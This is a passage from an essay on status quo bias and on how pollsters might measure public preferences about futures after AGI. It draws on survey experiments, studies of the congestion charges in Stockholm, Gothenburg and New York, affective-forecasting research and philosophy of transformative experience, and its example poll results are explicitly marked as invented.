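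Status quo bias may not be the only bias in these debates, as Christian Weidemann also recognizes in his 2009 chapter on the onus of proof in applied ethics. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that opponents of a change could accuse its supporters of a bias towards the new. The reversal test does not test for that bias, but a pollster can adapt it to do so. A man who thinks that both 2% and 10% would be better than the present 5% should have to explain that coincidence, just as Marta has to explain hers.

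### Questions to ask someone who prefers the present

1. Would you accept the change if it had already happened and everyone had settled in? If so, the objection is to the transition.
2. What evidence would be enough for you to go ahead, and is anyone likely to get it? A person who is waiting for evidence should be able to describe it.
3. If the change went wrong, could people undo it? If they could do so easily and cheaply, there is less reason to wait.
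4. Who would suffer from a delay, and have you counted that cost? A delay can also do harm that nobody can undo.
5. What valuable thing would the change destroy, and could people keep it in another form? "The way we live" is too vague to be a good answer.
6. Do the people who are worst off under the present arrangement also want to keep it? If not, the arrangement may be protecting other people's advantages.

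## Measuring the pull of the present with survey experiments

Marta could give a good answer to all six questions and still favour 5% partly because it is the present share. She can't say what she would have wanted if the share had been 8%, so more questions won't settle whether the present share influenced her. But a pollster can learn something about people like her by randomly dividing a large sample into groups. Every group gets the same options, but each reads that a different one is already in place. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their choices differ by more than chance would explain, the cause must be what they read.

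### The same options with a different starting point

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students at Boston University and Harvard a questionnaire about imaginary decisions, such as how to invest an inheritance or divide a road-safety budget. In the neutral version of a question, all the options were new, while in the other versions one option was already in place. In one version of the inheritance question, for instance, much of the money was already invested in a moderately risky company, and moving it would cost very little.

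One question was about an academic choosing between a college on the East Coast and one on the West Coast. In the neutral version, 74% of students chose the East Coast. Among students who read that they already worked on the West Coast, only 21% did. These groups had only 31 and 38 students, and most of the other differences were smaller. Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled all the answers and summed them up in two equations:

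- share choosing an option that is already in place = 17 points + 0.83 × its share in the neutral version
- share choosing it when another option is in place = 0.83 × its share in the neutral version

If two options would split people evenly in the neutral version, the one already in place gets about 59%. An option that only 10% would otherwise choose rises to about 25% if it is already in place, but one that 90% would choose rises only to about 92%. The status quo matters less when people have a strong preference. Few people have a settled view of life after AGI, so I expect it to matter a good deal there.

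The starting point also affects how much of something people want. Students playing a water commissioner decided how much water a town should get in a drought. On average, they gave it 153,000 acre-feet when the previous commissioner had given it 100,000, and 200,000 when he had given it 300,000. If Marta is like these students, the share of decisions she would leave to AI will rise as the actual share rises, but more slowly.

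Samuelson and Zeckhauser discussed the results with the students afterwards. Most accepted that the group as a whole had shown the bias, but were slightly sceptical that they had shown it themselves. A pollster therefore can't measure this bias by asking people whether the present influenced them.

Status quo bias has several possible explanations. One is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. A woman who leaves paid work might lose colleagues and gain free time. If she had never had a job, taking one would mean losing free time and gaining colleagues. She might refuse either change because the loss would weigh more than the gain. People also tend to regret a bad result more if they caused it by acting than if they did nothing, and they like to think their past choices were good ones. Samuelson and Zeckhauser concede that some answers may have a more reasonable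 basis. A student who knows little about road safety might keep the existing budget because she assumes somebody had a good reason for it. The experiment can show that the starting point changed her answer, but not which of these explanations is correct.

### Repeating the experiment

Many of the original comparisons involved few students. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, calculate that the original study had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects as large as those it found. They asked 311 Americans recruited online two of the questions, and about a year later asked another 316 four questions. Before seeing the choices, participants had to show that they understood which option was already in place.

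The bias appeared again in the questions about the road-safety budget, the inheritance and the college job, and was strongest for the budget. It was weak or absent in the fourth question, about the colour of a new car.

Xiao and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Changing the colour cost nothing, the dealer had proposed the existing colour only two days earlier, and most people know which colours they like. People may also have assumed that a public budget had already survived a lot of scrutiny. The researchers did not test these explanations, but if the explanations are right, the bias should be fairly strong in questions about AI futures, which are public matters with uncertain results.

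### Keeping a real service or a real gift

The imaginary cases don't show whether people behave this way about things they really have. *Consumer Rationality and the Status Quo* (Hartman, Doane and Woo, 1991) studied California households' preferences about their electricity supply. Customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability, including their present service. Some had a much more reliable supply than others.

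Bostrom and Ord report that 60.2% of the customers with the reliable supply chose to keep it, while 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of the customers with the unreliable supply, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the more reliable service.

These households were not randomly assigned to their service, so the groups may have had different needs. For example, people who often lose power may have bought a generator, which would make a reliable supply worth less to them. Still, it would be surprising if about six in ten households in each group happened to have the one service of the six that suited them best.

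Random assignment is easier with small gifts. In an experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, some students received a mug for filling in a questionnaire and others received a large bar of chocolate. Both groups could then swap, but about 90% of the students kept what they had. If the gift had not affected their preferences, about half should have wanted to swap.

Bostrom and Ord do not count this as clear evidence of an error, because the students may have become fond of their mugs, and it is no mistake to keep a mug you like more now that you own it. The same problem is much larger with AI futures, since a respondent may be attached to her husband's company in the evenings or to a trade she has practised for thirty years. An experiment about an imaginary country can leave out such attachments, but it then measures something slightly different from what she would want for herself.

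### Judging things by their age

Psychologists have also tested whether people think better of something merely because it exists or has existed for a long time. *Longer is Better?*, by Scott Eidelman, Jennifer Pattershall and Christian Crandall, describes five experiments. Each one after the first ruled out an explanation that the previous one had left open.

In the first experiment, people compared two possible requirements for a university degree. They rated the existing requirement more highly the longer they thought it had been in place. Loss aversion might have explained this, since choosing between the two could lead to a change. The second experiment therefore offered no choice and varied only how old acupuncture was said to be. People rated it more highly when they thought it was older, but they could reasonably have assumed that a useless treatment would have died out.

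That reasoning applies less well to beauty. In the next two experiments, people found a painting more pleasing and a tree more beautiful when they believed it was older, though they might still have inferred from its age that other people admired it. In the last experiment, everyone tasted the same chocolate, but half believed the brand had been on sale for 3 years and half believed it had been on sale for 73. Those who believed it was the older brand rated the chocolate higher. Asked why, people mentioned its taste, texture and smell, and nobody mentioned how long it had been on sale.

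The tendency to favour what has existed longer would count against any AI future, because none has existed yet. Some people may be more prone to this tendency than others. *Change resistance moderates existence and longevity biases* (2016) links it to a person's resistance to change, and finds that Americans who identified more strongly as Republican were the ones who favoured a long-standing practice. An average for the whole sample could hide these differences.

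Age may matter in another way, because people grow up with some technologies and see others arrive. Smiley and Fisher (2022), in *The Golden Age Is Behind Us*, ran four studies with a total of 2,454 adults. In the first, they told participants about aerogel, a very light material that few had heard of, and randomly assigned them to read that it dated from either 15 years before their birth or 15 years after. Those given the earlier date thought better of its effect on society. In the other three studies, people's age when a technology appeared strongly predicted what they thought of it, but because those studies didn't assign dates at random, the result could partly reflect other differences between older and younger people.

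The aerogel result is rather fragile. Wu (2025), in *Replication of Study 1 by Smiley & Fisher (2022, Psychological Science)*, repeated the study with 396 people. On a scale from −3 to 3, those who thought aerogel was invented before they were born rated it 1.15 on average, and the others rated it 1.04. A difference that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.327). The replication could have missed a real effect, because a study of this size had only about a 70% chance of detecting one as large as Smiley and Fisher reported. Still, a pollster shouldn't assume that a technology's age makes much difference on its own.

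If growing up with AGI does affect how people judge it, today's polls about life after AGI have a limitation, because none of the adults answering them grew up with AGI.

Fondness for the past does not necessarily make people hostile to AI. *Juxtaposing nostalgia and declinism* (Dang et al., 2026) distinguishes nostalgia from declinism, the belief that society used to be better and is getting worse. In the experiment, people made to feel nostalgic supported AI research more than people led to think about decline. Knowing that a respondent is nostalgic therefore does not explain why she rejects an AI future.

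### The experience machine

None of these experiments involves a change to someone's whole life. The nearest case that researchers have tested is Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined that scientists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to write a great novel or make a friend while you were floating in a tank. You would choose the experiences in advance, and once inside you would believe they were real. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life. He thought people would refuse because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if they did.

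Plugging into the experience machine resembles moving to an AI future in some ways, since both would change nearly everything at once and nobody can try either first. But the people and events in an AI future would usually be real, so someone might refuse the machine and still welcome a world without jobs. The studies are useful here because researchers have tried to separate objections to the machine from a preference for one's present life.

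De Brigard (2010), in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?*, reversed the question by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along because of a mistake. They could leave, or stay and forget the conversation. When told only that their real life was nothing like the one they knew, 46% chose to stay. When told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87% chose to stay. When told they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, half still chose to stay.

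If contact with reality mattered more to people than anything else, nearly all of them should have left the machine, at least when their real life was in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people who refuse to plug in may be refusing to give up the life they know. I think this is probably part of the explanation, but his question doesn't exactly reverse Nozick's. Nozick offers a life much more pleasant than the present one, whereas staying in De Brigard's machine means going on with an ordinary life. Leaving would also mean losing everyone the participant knows, so a student might stay because she can't bear to leave her mother, even if she doesn't care much about the status quo in general.

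Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, tried to remove both influences. When he used a version close to Nozick's, 84% of participants refused to plug in, some for reasons the scenario had ruled out, such as that the machine might break down. He then told people about a stranger who, without knowing it, had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with most of his best experiences in the machine. The stranger now had to choose one or the other for good, and participants had to say which would be best for him, ignoring effects on his family and friends.

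When neither life was the status quo, 55% chose the machine, so at most 45% chose reality, compared with the 84% who had refused to plug in. The difference can't be attributed to status quo bias alone, because Weijers also asked participants to choose for a stranger and told them to ignore everyone else's interests. Someone might advise a stranger to take the pleasant option but hold herself to a different standard.

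Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's Experience Machine*, varied what people were offered. About three in ten would use the machine, but about half would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences, and a large majority would take a pill that helped them function better. So the machine's tank and wires may account for some refusals. Pollsters who describe an AI future need to be as careful about incidental details, since people may reject a city full of robots because they dislike the robots, even if they would accept the rest of that future.

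### A poll with three versions

A pollster can combine the best features of these experiments in one poll about an AI future. All respondents read about two plans for a distant country. Under the first, most adults work for a living, much as they do now. Under the second, AI does nearly all the work, and every adult receives an equal, secure income from it. Neighbouring countries have lived under each plan for fifty years, and both have been safe and stable. Either plan could begin tomorrow without cost or disruption.

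The pollster then assigns each respondent at random to one of three versions, which differ only in the country's starting point. The last column contains invented results.

| Version | What respondents read about the country | Share choosing paid work |
|---|---|---|
| Paid work exists | It has always had paid work and is considering the AI plan | 62% |
| The AI plan exists | It has always had the AI plan and is considering paid work | 44% |
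| Neither exists | It is new and must choose its first plan | 52% |

All of them answer the same question: "Which plan would be better for the people who live there?"

The record of the neighbouring countries is there to keep an existing plan from seeming safer merely because somebody has tried it. Asking about a distant country, as Weijers asked about a stranger, keeps the respondent's own job and friends out of the answer. The pollster should check that people know which plan the country already has before showing them the choices, and afterwards ask which parts of the description they didn't believe. If the three groups doubt the AI plan to different degrees, part of the gap between them would come from disbelief.

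The poll also has to be large enough. Suppose the pollster wants to detect a difference between 50% in one group and 40% in another. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (80% power), with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. The number of people needed in each group is approximately:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² = 7.84 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 384.2

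The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The terms in the second bracket measure how much yes-or-no answers vary within each group. Rounding up gives 385 people per group, or 1,155 for all three. To detect a difference half as large, between 50% and 45%, the pollster would need about 1,560 people per group.

### What an 18-point gap means

In the invented results, support for paid work is 18 points higher when the country already has it than when the country already has the AI plan. With 385 people in each group, the margin of error on that gap is about 7 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The groups differed only in the starting point, so the starting point changed the result. The gap is about what Samuelson and Zeckhauser's equations imply for two evenly matched options.

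The poll doesn't show that 18% of the public is biased toward the existing plan. In the simplest case, 44% of people would always choose paid work, 38% would always choose the AI plan, and 18% would choose whichever plan was already in place. But some people may like change. Suppose 34% would always choose paid work, 28% would always choose the AI plan, 28% would choose whichever plan was in place, and 10% would choose whichever plan was new. In both cases, 62% would choose paid work when it was already in place, and 44% would choose it when the AI plan was. Since each person reads only one version, the pollster can't tell these cases apart or know whether Marta's answer depends on the starting point.

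People's answers can depend on which arrangement is the status quo without being biased, in the sense of reflecting an unjustified preference. One respondent may predict that people who have always had jobs would miss them, and that people who have never had jobs would miss their freedom. That prediction might be right. Another may share Cohen's view that a valuable way of life deserves some protection because it exists. The pollster could ask people for their reasons, although the chocolate experiment suggests that they may leave out the one that influenced their answer.

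The 52% in the neutral version is close to the midpoint between 62% and 44%, which suggests that the two starting points shift answers by about the same amount in opposite directions. But that doesn't make 52% the correct answer, because the people in the neutral group still live in a world of paid work. They may favour what they know even when the country in the question is new, which would make 52% too high, or many of them may be sick of their jobs and underrate what jobs could be, which would make it too low. They could also be wrong about which country would be better to live in without being biased towards the present.

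For the same reason, a gap of zero would not prove that people had no status quo bias. One sentence about a distant country may be too weak to offset the effect of forty years of going to work.

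## Predicting how people would feel after the change

Marta might say that she opposes letting AI make more public decisions because she would feel powerless. Survey experiments can't test that prediction. They can show that a country's starting point influenced people's answers, but not how anyone would feel after years under the other plan. Better evidence comes from people who said what they expected or wanted before a change and then lived through it.

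### Common errors in forecasting feelings

In 1998, the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson and their colleagues asked university teachers how happy they would be in the years after getting or being refused a permanent post. The teachers expected a refusal to make them much less happy for a long time. But teachers who had been refused a post within the past five years were only slightly less happy than those who had got one.

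People overestimate how strongly an event will affect their feelings and for how long, which psychologists call the impact bias. According to *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, they often predict correctly whether a feeling will be good or bad. So Marta may well be right that she would dislike having less say, but wrong about how much it would trouble her after three years.

*Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* describes two main causes. Focalism means concentrating on the central feature of a future event and neglecting whatever else will be happening. Immune neglect means underestimating one's ability to recover and adjust. Marta may be picturing the morning when a machine rejects her planning application and forgetting the hundreds of mornings when no public decision concerns her. She may also overlook that she would learn how to appeal.

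The best-known study of focalism, *Does living in California make people happy?* (Schkade and Kahneman, 1998), surveyed 1,993 students in California and the Midwest. The two groups were about equally satisfied with their lives, but both expected someone like themselves to be happier in California. Californians did enjoy their weather more, though students thought climate mattered more to people in the other region than to people in their own.

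Schkade and Kahneman began this study to find out how well people can predict the effect of a changed climate on future generations (quoted in Econlib, 2010). They suspected that people would exaggerate the harm by underestimating how well those generations would adapt. Forecasts about people who grow up with AGI could go wrong in the same way, though the students in the study had the much easier task of comparing two existing regions.

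Wilson and other colleagues found a partial remedy in 2000. Football fans made less extreme predictions about their feelings after a game if they first thought about what else they would be doing that week. A pollster could likewise ask Marta to describe an ordinary Tuesday five years after the change before asking how she would feel.

Psychologists disagree about how large the impact bias is. Many studies ask people how they will feel "in general" some time after an event, and people may answer as if asked how they will feel about the event. *Using emotion to guide decisions* reports that forecasts are more accurate when people predict their feelings about the event. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* calls it "too simple" to conclude that people generally overestimate how strongly they will feel, since some studies find underestimates and others find accurate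 forecasts.

This is only partly reassuring about polls on AI futures, because Marta may know exactly how she would feel whenever she thought about the AI's powers but not how often she would think about them.

One classic result on focusing attention has also replicated poorly. Schkade and Kahneman cite a study that asked students how happy they were and how many dates they had had in the past month. The answers correlated at 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when it came second. In 2018 Many Labs 2, a large replication project, asked people similar questions about their relationships and their lives as a whole, and the order made almost no difference to the correlation. Mentioning jobs before asking about happiness may therefore distort answers less than the older study suggests.

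### What people get used to

The most famous study of habituation is small and often misreported. In 1978 Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people recently paralysed in accidents, and 22 others for comparison. On a scale from 0 to 5, average ratings of present happiness were 4.00 among the winners, 3.82 in the comparison group and 2.96 in the paralysed group. The paralysed people were clearly less happy than the comparison group, though writers often cite the study as proof that people recover from almost anything. The researchers also had no record of anyone's happiness before the win or the accident, so they couldn't show that anyone had returned to an earlier level. With so few winners, they could easily have missed a real gain.

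Panel studies are better evidence because they follow the same people for years. In 2007, Richard Lucas used German and British panels to study people who became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by 0.4 to 1.3 standard deviations, depending on the group, and recovered little over the following years. In 2008, Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee estimated from British data that people recovered more, but still only 30% to 50% of the loss.

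The evidence on money is also mixed. Rafael Di Tella and colleagues followed 7,812 people in Germany from 1984 to 2000. About two-thirds of the effect of a higher income on happiness had disappeared after four years, while the effect of higher status lasted. But a 2020 study of Swedish lottery players by Erik Lindqvist and colleagues found that winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives more than ten years later, though the effect on their happiness was smaller. People may therefore be equally mistaken to expect that abundance would delight them for life or that it would bore them for life. The result may also depend on whether researchers ask about mood or satisfaction.

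Healthy people tend to think illness is worse than patients say it is. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues had 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people record their mood on handheld computers when prompted at random moments during a week. The researchers found no evidence that the patients were less happy, though healthy people had predicted that dialysis would make a person much less happy.

Patients' experience doesn't settle how good life with a condition is, because current and former patients can disagree. Dylan Smith and colleagues found in 2006 that people who used to have a colostomy rated life with one about as low as people who had never had one, while current patients rated it higher. Either the current patients were making the best of something they couldn't change, or the former patients had forgotten how well they coped. The same uncertainty arises when most of a city's residents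 change their minds about a policy.

### Congestion charges in Stockholm

In January 2006 Stockholm began charging drivers who crossed into or out of the inner city, at first as a trial. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, compares six surveys that asked people how they would vote on the charges. Excluding the undecided, support fell from 43% in 2004 to 34% in 2005, just before the trial. It then rose to 53% after four months of charges, 65% in late 2007 and 68% in 2011. The total rise is 34 points measured from 2005, but 25 points measured from 2004.

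The charges reduced traffic across the boundary by about 22% and congestion by 30% to 50%. This may not fully explain why people changed their minds, because their beliefs about the effects changed little. Between 2006 and 2007, support rose by 12 points while belief in the benefits stayed the same, and by 2011 those beliefs were roughly back to their 2004 level. Even among people who thought the charges had no effect, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Among drivers who paid often, support rose from 15% to 53%.

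Many residents also forgot that they had changed their minds. In 2006, 29% said they had become more positive that year, but in a 2007 survey only 13% said they had become more positive in 2006. People's memories of their earlier opinions are unreliable, so a pollster has to record opinions before a change.

Eliasson's preferred explanation is that people came to see the charges as a different kind of issue. At first, the charges were a broken election promise and the subject of a moral fight about cars. Before the trial, 39% of newspaper articles on the subject were negative and 3% positive. Once it began, 22% were negative and 42% positive. After the referendum, politicians earmarked the revenue for a new bypass, all the parties came to accept the charges, and people argued about them as they might argue about bus fares.

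### Seven explanations in Gothenburg

Gothenburg introduced its charges in January 2013, and researchers sent out surveys two months before and ten months after. *Scandinavian Toll Cordons' Effects* (Franklin, Eliasson and colleagues, 2016) reports 1,582 replies to the first survey and 1,426 to the second. Again excluding the undecided, support for the charges and the transport projects they helped to fund rose from 33% to 50%. The researchers then estimated how much of the rise each of seven explanations could account for.

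| Possible explanation | What the surveys showed | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| The benefits were larger than people expected | Belief in the benefits fell | None |
| The harms were smaller than people expected | Belief in the harms fell too | At most 9% |
| The charges helped pay for better public transport | This made almost no difference | About 2% |
| Related attitudes changed, such as views on taxes | They changed slightly | About 11% |
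| People linked the charges to different issues | The same attitudes predicted support in both years | None found |
| Loss aversion | Support rose about equally among people who paid a lot and people who paid little | None found |
| Status quo bias | It accounts for the change that the others left unexplained | More than two-thirds |

Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, likewise conclude that status quo bias was the main cause, but they did not measure it directly. The other explanations account for at most 22% of the 17-point rise, and the researchers attribute the remaining 13 points or so to status quo bias. Those points would also include the effect of anything the survey did not ask about, such as relief that the argument was over.

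Hess and Börjesson (2019), in *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*, reach a similar conclusion from data on four cities. They attribute the rise mainly to "status quo acceptance" rather than to changed attitudes or a gap between expected and experienced costs.

In September 2014, however, a majority in Gothenburg voted against the congestion charges. Franklin and colleagues attribute the result largely to growing dislike of a railway tunnel that the revenue would help fund. The International Transport Forum's slides *Swedish congestion charges long term effects* describe Swedish support as unstable and show that it declined after the charges were revised.

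### New York's toll

New York began charging most drivers $9 to enter lower Manhattan on 5 January 2025. Streetsblog Massachusetts' *Globe/Suffolk Poll Confirms That Fewer Drivers Would Clog City's Roadways* (2026) cites Siena College polls from before and after the toll began. In December 2024, 29% of voters in New York State supported the toll and 51% opposed it. By March 2025, support was 33% and opposition 40%, so opposition fell more than support rose. City voters favoured keeping the toll by 42% to 35% in March, but comparing that result with the December figures would exaggerate the change because the December figures cover the whole state.

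New Yorkers had many new facts to learn. According to amNewYork's *Congestion pricing*, the transport authority counted 27 million fewer vehicles in the zone during the first year, a fall of 11%, and weekday car speeds rose by 4%. But most of those results came after the March poll. The federal government had also already demanded, in February, that the state end the toll, and some voters may have warmed to it because President Trump opposed it. *How Kathy Hochul Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Congestion Pricing* (Trotter, 2026) describes how the state's governor paused the toll, brought it back at a lower price and became its most visible champion after Trump attacked it again.

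### Approval within days

Support that rises over a year could have many causes. In three field studies, the psychologist Kristin Laurin therefore looked at the days just before and after a change, when people had little time to learn or get used to anything (*Inaugurating Rationalization*, 2018).

The first study was about San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles. People surveyed just after the ban took effect viewed it more favorably than people surveyed just before. The two groups were made up of different people, so they may have differed in other ways.

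The second study followed 248 smokers in Ontario, which was about to ban smoking in parks and on restaurant patios. All of them first estimated how much of their smoking they did in such places. Those who answered again after the ban gave a lower estimate for that same period, while those who answered again just before it did not. Laurin suggests that the smokers asked after the ban had adjusted their memories so that it would seem to affect them less.

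In the third study, 621 Americans rated Donald Trump's presidency twice before his inauguration in January 2017 and once within three days after it. Their ratings rose once he was in office. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, ratings tended to rise even among people who had wanted another candidate or thought he performed badly at the inauguration. The association's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* reports that ratings rose whether or not people said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion of him.

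Laurin concludes that polls about a planned policy overestimate how much people will oppose it once it takes effect. Her studies make a quick shift in opinion plausible, but they don't show that it lasts, and it may not always be large. When a university in Lebanon banned tobacco on campus, support among smokers rose from 66% to 73% in a year, according to *Evaluating a tobacco-free university policy*, but that change could easily be due to chance. The share of smokers who wanted exceptions did fall, from 79% to 59%.

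### Learning, getting used to it, or justifying it

When support rises after a change, people may have learned facts, got used to the new arrangement, or justified something they could no longer avoid. How far to trust the later opinion depends on which of these explanations is right.

People's later opinion of a change is clearly better evidence than their earlier one only if they changed their minds because they learned something. Suppose a policy is equally likely to be good or bad for people. If people learn the facts from experience, perhaps 90% of good policies and 30% of bad ones end up popular. Popularity then raises the chance that the policy is good from 50% to 75%, since 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. But if people justify whatever they are stuck with, perhaps 80% of both good and bad policies end up popular, and the chance that a popular policy is good stays at 50%.

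People may learn facts about their own lives rather than about traffic. *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial* (2009) argues that residents learned from experience how the charges affected their own well-being. A driver who dreaded the charges might discover that she could easily take the bus. That would be a good reason to change her mind, and a survey about congestion would miss it. This explanation fits residents without cars less well, because they had little to discover and their support rose too.

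Researchers can test the role of facts by giving them to randomly chosen people. In *Status quo bias drives public support for drug policy in the USA*, Hamrak and Simonovits (2026) found that Americans were much more willing to allow drugs that are already legal than imaginary drugs with the same properties. Information about harm cut that difference from about 39 points to about 22. If informing people before a change shifts their opinions as much as living through it does, learning is a good explanation for the later rise.

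Habituation is harder to interpret. If Marta stopped feeling powerless after two years, her forecast of lasting misery would have been wrong, and feeling better would be a real gain. But it would not show that her say in public decisions had been worthless. Sen's widows were still in poor health after they had got used to it. Habituation should take time and be strongest in the people a change affects most, which doesn't match the similar rise across groups in Gothenburg.

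Justification should appear quickly and weaken if people get another chance to escape the change. Franklin and colleagues report that opposition to road tolls in Norwegian cities fell after the tolls began, then grew again when politicians discussed whether to continue them. This pattern fits justification quite well, although a new campaign could also have revived old complaints.

Stockholm's referendum on congestion charges is harder to explain by status quo bias. The city switched the charges off before the vote, so the status quo on voting day was a city without them, and residents could have kept it that way by voting no. A narrow majority, 53%, still voted to bring them back. Some of them may have learned something from the trial, or they may have come to think of the charges as normal.

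### From a toll to an AI future

A toll changes one price, leaves homes, jobs and families much as they were, and starts on a known date. Laurin thinks people begin to justify a policy when it becomes part of their present. But an AI future would probably arrive over years, with no single start date, so justification might be weaker, or it might happen in many small steps that no poll would detect.

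A pollster could not derive a fixed correction from these cases. Support rose by 17 points in a year in Gothenburg, by 34 points over six years in Stockholm, and by only 4 points in a few months across New York State. If 40% of people support an AI future today, a pollster could not tell from these figures whether 44% or 74% would support it later.

A meta-analysis in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* found no systematic difference in accuracy between forecasts of life-changing experiences and forecasts of ordinary ones, so the size of a change does not make forecasts useless. But the people in such studies could talk to others who had already been through the experience, while nobody can tell Ruth what a third century of life is like.

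The evidence on disability also counts against assuming that people would get used to anything. Life without a commute would probably soon feel normal. There is much less evidence that people would stop missing a say in how their country is run, and the toll studies don't provide any, since drivers in Stockholm kept their right to vote.

Checking what people had learned would also be harder. Researchers in Stockholm could compare residents' beliefs with traffic counts. But if AI systems ran a country and also supplied most of its news, favourable opinions of them might reflect which facts they reported. Somebody independent of the systems would have to keep records against which those opinions could be checked.

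Stockholm's order of events is a useful model for AI arrangements that can begin as local trials. A town could let AI make some of its planning decisions for two years, return them to officials, and then vote on whether to bring the AI back. Pollsters would ask residents about their opinions and factual beliefs before the trial, soon after it began, near its end, and after officials took over again. If support disappeared once people no longer had to live with the AI, they had probably been justifying it. If support lasted, and was highest among those who had learned most about how the decisions turned out, it would be much better evidence in the AI's favor.

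## Choosing between present and later preferences

Stockholm's residents had lived both with and without congestion charges when they voted on them. Nobody could hold such a vote on a whole AI future, because after fifty years most voters would have grown up in it, and living in it would have changed the rest. Suppose most people today reject a future in which a benevolent AI governs their country, but most of the people living in it would approve. Someone who has to decide now can't simply trust either group.

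Marta has only ever known human rule, which may be why she rejects the AI future. But her granddaughter Nadia, born into that future, would have adapted to her circumstances too. Nadia may think little of having a say in government because she has never had one. She may also favour rule by AI because it already exists. Each woman knows more than the other about the kind of government she has lived under.

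### Two kinds of contented people

The people who approve might be content and dependent on AI, which feeds, houses and heals them and makes every public decision well. It doesn't drug them or lie to them, and they can read any history they like. They have lost the skills they would need to run a country and don't miss those skills.

The people in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) are content for a different reason. The state grows embryos in bottles, sorts them into castes, and plays sleeping children recordings about how glad they are to belong to their caste. Adults who feel low take a drug called soma. Their approval is almost no evidence that their lives are good, because the state could have used similar recordings to make them approve of almost any life.

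The dependants' approval is better evidence, since they could learn exactly how they came to be this way and still approve. It would be stronger evidence still if they often complained. If they complain that the AI put a hospital in the wrong place but like the arrangement as a whole, living under AI has evidently not taken away their ability to criticize it. In Huxley's world, soma suppresses most complaints, and the authorities send persistent dissenters to islands.

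Mustapha Mond, a World Controller in Huxley's *Brave New World*, approves of his society although he knows what its other citizens are missing. He has read the banned books and, as a young man, chose a career in government over exile to an island. But he helps to run the system and can break its rules. His opponent John, "the Savage", grew up on a reservation with a volume of Shakespeare. That upbringing shaped John's hatred of the new world, just as the citizens' upbringing shaped their contentment. A reader who sides with John therefore needs a better reason than the influence of upbringing on what the citizens want.

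### Choosing to become someone else

L. A. Paul (2014), in *Becoming a Vampire*, asks you to imagine having a single chance to become a vampire, with no way back. All your friends have done it. They love their new lives, but say you have to be a vampire to know what it's like. Paul argues that you can't choose rationally by comparing what the two lives would be like, because you can't know what a vampire's life is like until you become one. She also thinks relying only on your friends' word would be suspect, since they now have the preferences of vampires.

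The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* distinguishes two kinds of change. An experience transforms a person epistemically if it teaches her what something is like and she could not have learned this any other way. It transforms her personally if it changes such things as her core preferences and life goals. Tasting durian for the first time transforms a person only epistemically. An AI future could transform Marta in both ways.

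Paul advises choosing according to whether you want to discover who you will become. That is reasonable when a person risks only her own life, but it's a poor basis for a vote, because a curious majority would impose the change on everyone else, including children. Paul also discusses deciding purely on general facts about how people respond to an experience, but finds this unsatisfying for a personal decision because it leaves out what the experience would be like for you. A government has better reason to decide this way, but nobody yet has such facts about life after AGI.

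### Being glad afterwards

People often decide to do something because they expect to be glad they did it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, thinks this reasoning is often sensible. She was choosing between working on a paper and going to a film, and could tell she would be glad the next day if she worked. But a fourteen-year-old girl could reason the same way about having a baby now. The girl would love the child and be glad she had it, yet Harman thinks she should wait.

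Harman doesn't think the girl's later gladness would be a mistake. Loving someone can make it reasonable to prefer that they exist, even if waiting would have been better. But the girl has no child to love yet, so she doesn't have that reason now. Beliefs may work differently. If you know that you will reasonably believe something tomorrow, when you are at least as well informed, there is a case for believing it today, because the truth will be the same. But what you can reasonably prefer may change, because you may love different people.

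Harman lists several things that would undermine the reasoning:

1. The gladness would be unreasonable, as it would be if a drug made someone harm herself and feel pleased about it.
2. It would rest on misleading evidence.
3. It would come from love for someone or attachment to them.
4. It would come from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

The first applies to people whom soma keeps happy. The last two would apply to almost everyone in any AI future, good or bad, that had lasted a while. After thirty years, Marta would have grandchildren who would not otherwise have been born, and she could hardly imagine who she would have been without the change.

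So it matters why people are glad. If Marta is glad because an AI system found her cancer early, that is also a reason to think the change was good, as with Harman's paper. If she is glad because she can't bear the thought of a world without Nadia, her gladness is reasonable, but it gives her little reason today to choose that future.

### Comparing lives from the inside

Suppose Marta scores each world from 0 to 10, once today and once after thirty years in the AI world:

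| Who is scoring | Present world | AI world |
|---|---|---|
| Marta today | 8 | 3 |
| Marta after thirty years under AI | 4 | 9 |

In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) argues that how good a life is for you depends on how you would feel about it while leading it, not on how you would feel about it if you never led it. In one of his examples, a person would score two lives at −20 each if she led the first, and at 20 each if she led the second. Bykvist would count only her score for each life while leading it. She would hate the first (−20) and love the second (20), so the second is surely better for her, even though she would never prefer one to the other.

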